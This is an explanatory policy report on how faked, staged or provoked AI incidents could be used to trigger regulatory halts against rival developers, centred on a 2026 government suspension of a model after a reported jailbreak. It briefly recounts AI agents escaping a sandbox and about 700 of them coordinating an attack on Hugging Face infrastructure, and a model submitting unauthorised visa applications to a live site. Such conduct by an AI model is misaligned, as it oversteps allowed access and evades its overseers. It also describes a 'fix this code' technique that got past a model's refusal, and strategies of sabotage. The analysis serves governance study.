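# Staged, provoked and fabricated AI incidents as a way to force a competitor to halt

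## How an incident could stop an AI developer, and how that could be abused

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A law that applies only to them needs a more precise definition, which could be based on size. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a framework from Anthropic that would cover firms that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

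An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or does something nobody authorised, or in which someone alleges that it did. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a mild one at Anthropic, which was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model went to a live State Department website instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them.

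A few laws and a number of proposals provide for halts in response to incidents. A halt is a stop to training, testing or deployment that an authority orders or developers agree among themselves, and it may cover one model, one developer or many. The trigger is the condition in the rule that starts the halt once somebody judges that the facts meet it. Such rules appeal partly because people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become may still agree that work should stop after a serious accident.

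But if an incident can stop a developer, anyone who wants that developer to stop has a reason to stage, provoke or fabricate one. That could be a rival company, a foreign state, an activist or an employee of the developer. The result would be a false trigger, meaning a halt based on an incident that should not have counted.

### From claim to restart

A halt that follows an incident passes through six stages.

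1. Claim. A claimant reports an incident and asks for action. This may be the victim, a researcher, a competitor, a government or the developer itself.
2. Verification. Someone establishes that the event happened as the claimant described it.
3. Attribution. Someone establishes whose system acted, and whether a person was steering it.
4. Decision. A regulator, a court, a company's management or a group of developers judges whether the facts meet the trigger. The standard of proof is how probable the claim must be before work stops.
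5. Scope. The deciding body fixes which models, activities and developers must stop, and for how long.
6. Restart. Someone settles what the developer must show before work resumes.

Even with an honest claimant and a cooperative developer, the early stages take time. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke out of their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, notes in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The first public account described a single system straying in pursuit of its test objective. By late August investigators had found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had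 exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. An authority that set the scope of a halt using the first account would have relied on a badly wrong description, which in this case understated the incident.

### Four kinds of manipulation

The word "fake" covers several different things. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | What is true | What is false | Example |
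|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | Nothing | The event itself | A competitor's employee sends a regulator records of a break-in by a rival's AI agent. No break-in occurred. |
| Staged | The event | Its spontaneity | An activist instructs an agent to wipe a charity's files, then reports that the agent did it unprompted. |
| Provoked | The event and the system's part in it | The impression that it arose in ordinary use | A consultant in a rival's pay presses a chatbot for weeks until it gives a forbidden answer, then reports a routine failure. |
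| Inflated | A smaller event | Its gravity, or the system's independence | An agent sends 20 stray emails, and a rival reports an autonomous attack on a mail network. |

Verification should expose a fabricated incident, provided the investigator can get the original records and not only the claimant's copies. It doesn't help with a staged incident, because the event did happen, and the investigator has to find out who arranged it. With a provoked incident, even identifying who provoked it doesn't settle the matter, because the system did what the claimant says. The question is then whether behaviour that someone worked to elicit should count, which is hard to answer because safety testers elicit bad behaviour on purpose and developers need them to. With an inflated incident, the dispute is over how serious it was, which affects both whether to order a halt and how broad to make it.

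California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report certain critical incidents. Perez quotes the wording on models that deceive their own developer, which covers the behaviour only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Deception provoked in a formal test is therefore excluded, but the clause might still cover deception provoked by an outsider who calls it ordinary use.

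How a regime defines an incident affects how easily someone could provoke one. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that each developer write a "national security case" before release, a structured argument that the model poses no such threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident. If one claim is that the model cannot help a non-specialist find and exploit software flaws, a person who coaxes out such help has produced an incident, even if nobody is harmed. Ortega justifies this breadth by noting that established regimes in fields such as aviation and nuclear power also count near misses. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency would coordinate emergency containment only where appropriate, so a weakened claim would lead to a report before any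 halt.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which the company shared with members of Congress in the autumn of 2026, is far narrower. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. No incident that the leading laboratories have disclosed has done damage on that scale. But because the threshold is based on risk rather than harm already done, a small incident could serve as evidence of a large danger, and a claimant would have reason to present it that way.

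### Stopping without cause and failing to stop

A halt rule can fail in two ways, and Perez illustrates both with the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, until a transit employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later. The opposite error is also possible, because anyone can press the button for no reason, and the sudden stop can injure riders.

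A false trigger can stop a developer without good cause. Most defences against false triggers, such as requiring stronger proof, letting fewer people complain or holding a longer inquiry, make any halt harder to obtain, so a real danger is more likely to continue. Fakes can also have this effect, because where they are common, a developer with a real incident to hide can dismiss the evidence as another fake. Writers on disinformation call this benefit the liar's dividend.

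Perez's figures are the best available guide to how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, though they need careful reading. They come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a nonprofit, whose May 2026 snapshot held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the method and had two language models from competing companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400. Without seeing each other's answers, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements under a procedure registered in advance.

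After the removal of 187 cases in which AI was incidental, 1,213 remained. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system.

The 241 stops break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Cases |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An administrative or executive order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
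| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Private firms account for 110 of these, counting both withdrawals and provider cut-offs. Someone who wanted to stop a system by deceit might therefore never need to convince a regulator, because frightening the developer or the company that hosts its product could be enough.

Perez judged that in 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody had an available means and did not use it. Of the other 632, where a stop was possible but absent, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology. That split depends partly on Perez's choice to class deepfakes and similar content harms as legal gaps. Cases involving physical harms or autonomous systems usually lacked the technology instead.

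The coding is less reliable than the precise counts make it look. The two models agreed on the stop mechanism in 80% of the retained cases and on feasibility in only 60%. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which both models had agreed, chosen because they were hard, and changed five. The database contains only reported incidents in which something went wrong. It therefore inflates the share of failures to stop and can hardly capture needless halts of harmless systems, which leave no harm to record. The coding also counts a "stop" only if the harm was interrupted while it was happening, so withdrawing a product after an accident is over does not count.

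The counts also cannot show how common manipulation is, or whether any developer has staged an incident to halt a rival. The database accepts alleged harms, and none of the three main coding questions covers whether somebody arranged the event.

### Which halt powers exist at the end of 2026

Perez also surveyed forty instruments of AI governance, including statutes, international codes, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding stop requirement, and all seven are enacted law. Several of the forty are not yet in force.

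| Instrument | Who may or must act | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployers must suspend a high-risk system; the European Commission can require withdrawal of a general-purpose model | For deployers, reason to consider that the system presents a risk |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central administrative agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
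| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | The Minister of Science and ICT | A finding, after investigation, that an operator breached its safety duties |
| China, Generative AI Interim Measures | Regulators | A provider's refusal to correct, or serious circumstances |
| China, Human-like Interactive AI Measures | Providers and regulators | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A provider must revoke a licence within 96 hours | A licensee's removal of the system's ability to label its output as AI-made |

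Vietnam's law comes closest to letting an incident alone trigger a halt, with Korea's emergency power not far behind. Under either one, a manipulator who could stage a convincing false incident would have most of what is needed to force a halt. Korea's newer act requires an investigation, which makes a quick fake harder to use but also makes the act of little use in an emergency. Perez also criticizes all seven for not fully explaining how authorities should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when operation may resume. An innocent developer could therefore be halted with no written procedure for resuming operation.

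Company policies work differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, commits the company to "halt further development" when a model reaches its Critical capability level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. The trigger is a capability that OpenAI itself measures, which an outsider would struggle to fake. OpenAI also decides how to interpret the trigger. When it reported in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, it paused internal work that did not meet strengthened controls but continued development. Some researchers and executives want developers to pause together, but no binding agreement requires it.

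### The federal position in the United States

The United States, home to most of the companies in question, has no statute that lets an authority halt a running AI system. Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for early government access to new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Even so, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. Because this power is improvised, a manipulator has no written trigger to aim for, but also no prescribed standard of proof to meet.

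The government's measures since then concern reporting and audits. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord is voluntary and has no provision for a halt. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

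In October President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days end in mid-February 2027. The force has commissioned a separate report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. It also plans a system through which laboratories would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets a model to give answers that its safeguards are meant to block, so the system would include reports of provoked behaviour from the start.

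According to MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news service, Clayton is considering making such reports mandatory. His response to the visa applications gives some idea of what would follow a report. He said officials told Anthropic to assist the affected organizations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat, but he did not mention a halt.

He has also rejected a general pause. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he told CNBC, as quoted in KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). His reason was that other countries are carrying on. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026) adds his view that coming second would increase the risks from America's adversaries. An administration with this view is unlikely to be receptive to a claim meant to stop the whole industry.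 It might be more receptive to a claim against one firm, particularly a foreign one.

The government also has little capacity to check a claim itself. Its AI testing centre in the Commerce Department has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and its publication of research has been halted, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). In a dispute over an incident, the government might have to rely on records from the accused developer or the accuser.

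Congress could change this. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to cut off access to a model or shut it down after an incident of a kind the bill defines. The developer would also have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its activity records, which would help anyone who later had to work out whether the incident was genuine. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, published after the November elections, the podcast host Rob Wiblin saw signs of supermajorities for mandatory incident reporting and perhaps for kill switches, though he was less sure of these than of other measures. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

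## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, from claim to restart

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is the closest case so far to a halt that began with an outsider's claim. Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak in testing that got around the model's safeguards. About a day later, the Commerce Department sent the directive that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. The claim, halt and restart all happened within three weeks. Nobody has publicly shown that the jailbreak led to any harm.

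Fable 5 belongs to Anthropic's Mythos class of models, introduced in April 2026. These models can find unknown flaws in software and link several of them into a working attack without human help. Anthropic therefore first gave access only to selected companies, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software. In June it released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous.

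The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and its earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Most of the rest come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
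| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the directive |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline for all users |
| 14 June | Cybersecurity specialists publish an open letter against the controls; Anthropic's technical staff are in Washington for talks |
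| 16 June | The talks have ended without agreement |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### Who made the claim

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, attributed the finding to a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government but did not name the partner. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) identified it as Amazon, citing a person close to the White House. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing the new model, and the company promptly told Anthropic. Jassy then mentioned it to White House officials on a call scheduled for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to take it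 to Bessent, which he did the same day. He added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model, including those of other laboratories.

Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. All six companies may have been passing on the same finding, so their number may not be strong corroboration. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

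Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and was one of the first Glasswing partners. It also supplies much of Anthropic's cloud computing. But it sells its own Nova models in competition with Claude, and TweakTown's *Anthropic's own $13 billion investor helped get the White House to ban* puts its investment in OpenAI about $2 billion above its investment in Anthropic. A halt would therefore have hurt Amazon as a shareholder and supplier but helped it as a competitor. The shareholder's loss could have been large, because Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to list its shares. These conflicting interests don't settle why Jassy spoke up.

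The reporting from June contains no evidence that Amazon acted in bad faith. Amazon told the developer first, as a responsible security researcher would, and it brought up the whole industry's models, which a company out to damage one rival would have had little reason to do. However, Herrera and Nolan think it almost certain that Jassy knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration, though they could not establish whether he expected export controls.

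Amazon's reason for running the tests is also unclear. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico report in which an unnamed source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. If the Politico source is right, the government helped produce the claim it then acted on.

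Parts of the government wanted controls before Amazon called. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report recounted by Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos and later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut that firm off. It was also suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a quarrel over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Sacks denied that this quarrel played any part. Even so, the claim against Anthropic came from a partner officials trusted and concerned a company they already distrusted. The same paper might not have had this effect if it had come from an unknown researcher or been about a company in better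 favour.

### What the researchers found, and who saw it

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, has given the most detailed outside description of Amazon's paper. Anthropic gave her the paper and asked for her opinion. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison 2026).

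By Moussouris's account, the researchers collected open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and wrote new code with planted flaws. They then asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, an older Anthropic model, to "review the code for security issues". Fable refused. When they asked the models to "fix this code" instead, Fable complied, and the researchers turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs through several manual steps. She concluded that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model to find a flaw, fix it and check that the fix works.

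The objection to her view, which Kahn (2026) explains in *Fix this code*, is that a model has to find a flaw before it can patch it, so an attacker could use the same request to find flaws in somebody else's software. Anthropic also disclosed that in one case Fable had produced code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw. Moussouris did not mention this.

Anthropic tested how much this mattered by giving the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable had found. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but people outside the company expected the same. The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (Stamos et al., 2026) stated that GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi could replicate the capability.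 SC Media describes Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, as the letter's leader. About 100 specialists had signed it by 15 June, but their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, since Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not yet read the paper. They were judging from their daily work with such models.

The retests address only part of the government's concern. Sacks argued that any way past Fable's guardrails was serious because they were all that separated the public from a cyberweapon. A bypass that produces only ordinary results might still be the first sign of a weakness that allows worse ones. Anthropic's reply is that it set the classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so a user who gets a borderline request past them is still some distance from the dangerous capabilities. The company said that testers, including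 the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. That makes a hidden larger weakness less likely, though Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

Although the researchers set out to elicit the behaviour, Amazon's finding doesn't fit the definition of a provoked incident because Amazon presented it as the result of a test. If anyone exaggerated the finding, it may have been the officials who read the paper rather than Amazon, which supplied it. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

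Albergotti also reported that the White House acted partly on a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. He could not establish which group it was or how officials had learned of this. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak. A real case of hostile access would have been much stronger grounds for a halt than a request to repair code. But Anthropic could not rebut an allegation it had not heard, and the public cannot tell whether it influenced officials more than Amazon's paper did.

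### Whether Anthropic refused to act

The participants agree that officials contacted Anthropic on 12 June and asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but they disagree about almost everything else. Sacks gave his version in a post on X, which *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarises. Unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic gave theirs to reporters, notably in *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026).

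| Question | Anthropic | Administration | Moussouris |
|---|---|---|---|
| How serious was the finding? | A narrow bypass that revealed minor, already known flaws | Serious, because it opened a way to Mythos's cyber capabilities | An ordinary defensive request |
| What evidence did the government provide? | Only verbal evidence, and no specifics in the directive | Officials regarded Amazon's findings as sufficient | She read the paper and thought it should never have led to export controls |
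| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | No, according to a source close to the company | Yes; chief executive Dario Amodei declined to fix or withdraw the model | She thought any fix would weaken the model for defenders |
| What should have happened? | A decision under a statutory process based on technical facts | A prompt fix or withdrawal | No controls on either model |

Some of the conflict may have arisen because the two sides meant different things by a fix. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow, and officials may have heard that as a refusal. One person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic initially said this was not a real issue and that it would do nothing. Anthropic believed that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, as it had said publicly when it released Fable. It could hardly have built a new safeguard in 90 minutes, so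 its only practical way to meet the ultimatum was to withdraw the model. The source at Anthropic said the 1 pm call came with no details about the threat. An official said that talks had been going on for hours before the call.

The two sides also dispute whether the government had accepted the risk beforehand. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to deploy Fable. An administration official replied that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Both statements could be true, in which case officials approved a model with a weakness its maker had disclosed, then stopped it when somebody found a jailbreak.

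The directive gave no details, but Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis for it. Perez notes that the government never published the directive or stated its legal basis, and disclosed no specific national-security finding. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was "on very shaky legal ground", because the powers behind it were never meant for software that the public uses over the internet. Anthropic nevertheless complied within five hours. A developer facing criminal penalties will usually halt before contesting an order, so in the short term a legally doubtful order is nearly as effective as a sound one.

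The blogger thezvi concluded in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there had been no jailbreak, but still thought Anthropic should have taken the model down when officials asked. He argued that a government needs the power to take such a model offline for good reason, and deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency. On that view, the fault lay in what the government did after the first hours, when it had time to check the jailbreak claim.

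No reviewer had the trust of both sides at that point. Officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios, and praise for her analysis from Chris Krebs, a cybersecurity official whom President Trump had fired, added to their distrust. Kahn suggests that Anthropic's choice of her may have contributed to the controls, but Axios describes it as adding to the anger after the models had gone offline. The dispute over her politics took the place of any technical response to her analysis.

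### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The directive required Anthropic to get government approval before giving access to either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, but it did not ban the models outright. US export rules treat the transfer of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

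The directive took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Even a check at login would not have been enough, because other companies had built the models into their internal tools, software and automated agents, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A foreign employee of one of those companies could use Fable without having an Anthropic account. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for all customers. It said that hundreds of millions of people had been able to use the model it was recalling.

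The halt was a poor match for the claim. Amazon's finding concerned Fable's safeguards, but the directive also took Mythos 5 away from the companies that were using it to repair critical software. Weaker models that could do the same things stayed on sale. An administration official told Axios that the government saw no comparable threat in models below Mythos's level, so the decision depended on the model's overall ability rather than on what the jailbreak had produced. By that reasoning, the government could halt a powerful model over a trivial finding and leave a weaker one on sale despite a more serious finding.

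The directive also did not restrict training. Anthropic could keep building new models and selling its other ones, including Opus 4.8. The rule on foreign nationals could still have slowed its research, because many of its staff were born abroad and needed the models for their work. But a rival that wanted to slow Anthropic's development, not only its sales, would have gained much less from this halt than from one that covered training. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a claim of this kind could lead to a halt in training.

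### What it took to restart

Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan describe a harsher demand, for guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say no known method can provide this, so the condition would have kept Fable offline indefinitely. By 18 June, according to Politico, the two sides were working on a deal that included a shared way to judge how dangerous future jailbreaks are.

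Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's paper. It reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Their finding on the old safeguards is awkward for the government's case because it suggests that the weakness Amazon found was small. However, the finding reached the public through Anthropic, which had an interest in publicising it.

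Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. The first half of that prediction looks too strong, since the classifier does block the technique, but the second half was right. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Moussouris describes as the daily work of defence in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She also thinks other US developers now feel pressure to install oversensitive guardrails so that the government doesn't single them out. A claim can therefore burden companies after the halt ends, including companies that nobody accused.

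Anthropic also made commitments that went well beyond the flaw, promising the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The company describes these as partly a continuation of existing work. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. The signatories of the open letter had asked for scientific evaluations, rules made through a democratic process, and time for a developer to repair a problem before enforcement. None of these more general measures was in place when Fable returned.

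With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score each one on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could learn the technique

If Anthropic's retests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first point. It would probably score high on the last, since anyone might type the same three words. Anthropic did not explain in its June post how to combine the scores, or who would settle disputes over them between the developer and the claimant. Several of the companies drafting the scale sell models that compete with Anthropic's, and one of them made the claim that led to Fable's suspension.

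## Who would gain from a false trigger

Amazon had reasons to want Fable on sale, as Anthropic's investor and supplier, and a reason to want it gone, as a competitor. Anyone considering a false claim would have to weigh gains and losses of the same sort. A simple condition sets them out. A false claim pays when

q(B − L) > c + dF

The left side is the claimant's expected gain, and the right side is its expected loss. The figures in the table are invented.

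| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | The chance that the claim causes a halt | 5% |
| B | The claimant's gain from the rival's halt | $2 billion |
| L | The claimant's own loss if the halt covers it too | 0 |
| c | The cost of the deception | $5 million |
| d | The chance that someone exposes it | 30% |
| F | The penalty on exposure, including lost business and reputation | $200 million |

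The claim has a 5% chance (q) of causing a halt worth $2 billion, so its expected gain is $100 million. Its expected cost is $65 million, which is $5 million plus a 30% chance of exposure and a $200 million penalty. The claim is therefore profitable on average, even though it would usually fail to cause a halt. If q were 2%, the expected gain would fall to $40 million and the claim would lose money. The break-even point is 3.25%. With q at 5%, the claim would lose money if the penalty exceeded about $317 million or the chance of exposure exceeded 47.5%.

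The result depends heavily on B, and $2 billion is a lot to gain from a short halt. A developer with $40 billion in annual sales takes in about $2.1 billion in 19 days, roughly the length of the Fable suspension. But most customers would wait or use the developer's older models, and the rest would go to several different competitors. If a tenth of the money reached the claimant, B would be about $200 million before the cost of serving the new customers, and q would have to be above 32.5%. A gain of $2 billion would have to come from something more lasting, such as winning long contracts from the developer or getting ahead in building the next model.

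The condition also ignores how its terms affect one another. A claimant who spends more on the deception may lower the chance of exposure. A careful investigation both lowers q and raises d. Early exposure would probably end the halt, which reduces B. Also, if F would bankrupt a company, that company will be more cautious than these averages suggest.

### A rival company

Economists have studied this way of hurting a competitor since the 1980s. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued that a firm can profit by raising its competitors' costs, even if none of them leaves the market. They contrasted this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up, then tries to recover its losses by raising prices. A large predator loses money faster than its smaller victim because it sells more. Raising a competitor's costs pays sooner,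 because the competitor has to cut its output or charge more, and the firm can then take its customers or raise its own price. It can also cost the firm almost nothing, as in their example of a compulsory product standard that shuts out competitors.

In their analysis, the strategy is profitable if it raises the price the firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. B − L makes the same comparison for a halt. A halt is an extreme case, since the rival cannot sell the product at any price for a while, but the smaller burdens that follow may matter as much. A competitor could gain from a claim that caused only a brief halt, or none, if the claim left the accused company with a worse product or heavier testing, as happened to Anthropic. Because q covers only halts, the condition understates the value of such a claim.

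A rival company might also care less about this year's sales than about finishing ahead, which makes the theory of contests relevant. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), Edward Lazear argued that a bigger pay gap between winners and losers makes employees competing for promotion work harder but also gives them more reason to undermine one another, so a firm that needs cooperation may do better with a smaller gap. For AI developers, the gap between winning and losing is very large if the first to build a far more capable system can shut the others out.

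*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. A lagging developer that learns its rival is close to deploying a decisive system may rush out an unsafe system of its own. The paper recommends combining verification with sharing the prize. Although the paper is about premature deployment, a laggard in that position would also have the most to gain from stopping the leader with a false claim. Sharing the prize would weaken both temptations by reducing what the laggard stands to gain.

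Competition among several developers provides some protection against false claims. Kai Konrad pointed out in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (2000) that a saboteur bears the cost alone while every other contestant benefits from the victim's weakness, so sabotage becomes less attractive as the number of contestants grows. If four competitors shared the $2 billion in the example equally, the claimant's share would be $500 million and its expected gain $25 million, less than the $65 million cost. A false claim is most tempting when two companies are far ahead of the rest.

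Companies are also the easiest claimants to deter with penalties, because they have assets to seize, contracts to lose and, in many cases, shareholders who can sue. But a company can lower d, the chance of detection, by acting through intermediaries. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, mentions one documented case of an AI company apparently funding an AI-generated news site that focused on discrediting critics. That case involved no false incident report, so it shows only that at least one company may have been willing to pay for disguised attacks. An executive who expects a bonus for beating a rival, and expects the company to pay any fine, may also accept a risk that the shareholders would not.

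The claimant's own exposure, L, is hard to keep at zero, because a frightening claim about one developer may lead customers and regulators to distrust all developers, and a halt may cover the claimant too.

### A rival state

A state stands to gain security as well as money. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would cede the lead to China. A Chinese strategist could see an advantage in that outcome, and an American one could see the same advantage in a halt that affected only Chinese developers. Fines do little to a foreign government and its agents may be out of reach of the courts, so it has to fear retaliation instead.

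Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, expect that a state which tries to dominate AI alone will meet preventive sabotage from its rivals. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for a form of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They consider sabotage relatively easy and sometimes hard for the victim to notice, and they describe an escalation from covert interference to attacks on data centres. They doubt that voluntary moratoria would hold.

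In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. Nobody has agreed which developments would justify an attack, states see little of each other's progress, and a victim may not know who attacked it. They also doubt that sabotage would do enough damage. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, raises the same doubts about unclear red lines and whether sabotage could prevent progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on the difficulty of seeing what a rival has achieved.

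AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that a state with sole access to superintelligence could completely dominate the others, so they would see it as an imminent threat to their existence. In its example, an American promise to use the technology peacefully would not reassure Russia. This is a good argument that states would want to stop each other, and MIRI agrees that they cannot be expected to sit idle, but the argument doesn't show that sabotage would work.

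A faked incident would avoid some of these difficulties. If the target country has a written halt rule, a foreign manipulator can learn from it what kind of event would stop a developer. The manipulator needs much less access to the rival's project than a saboteur does, and has to persuade the target's own authorities to halt it. The comparison below again uses invented figures, with L at zero.

| | Covert sabotage | Faked incident |
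|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping the project | 40% | 3% |
| Gain if the project stops | $5 billion | $5 billion |
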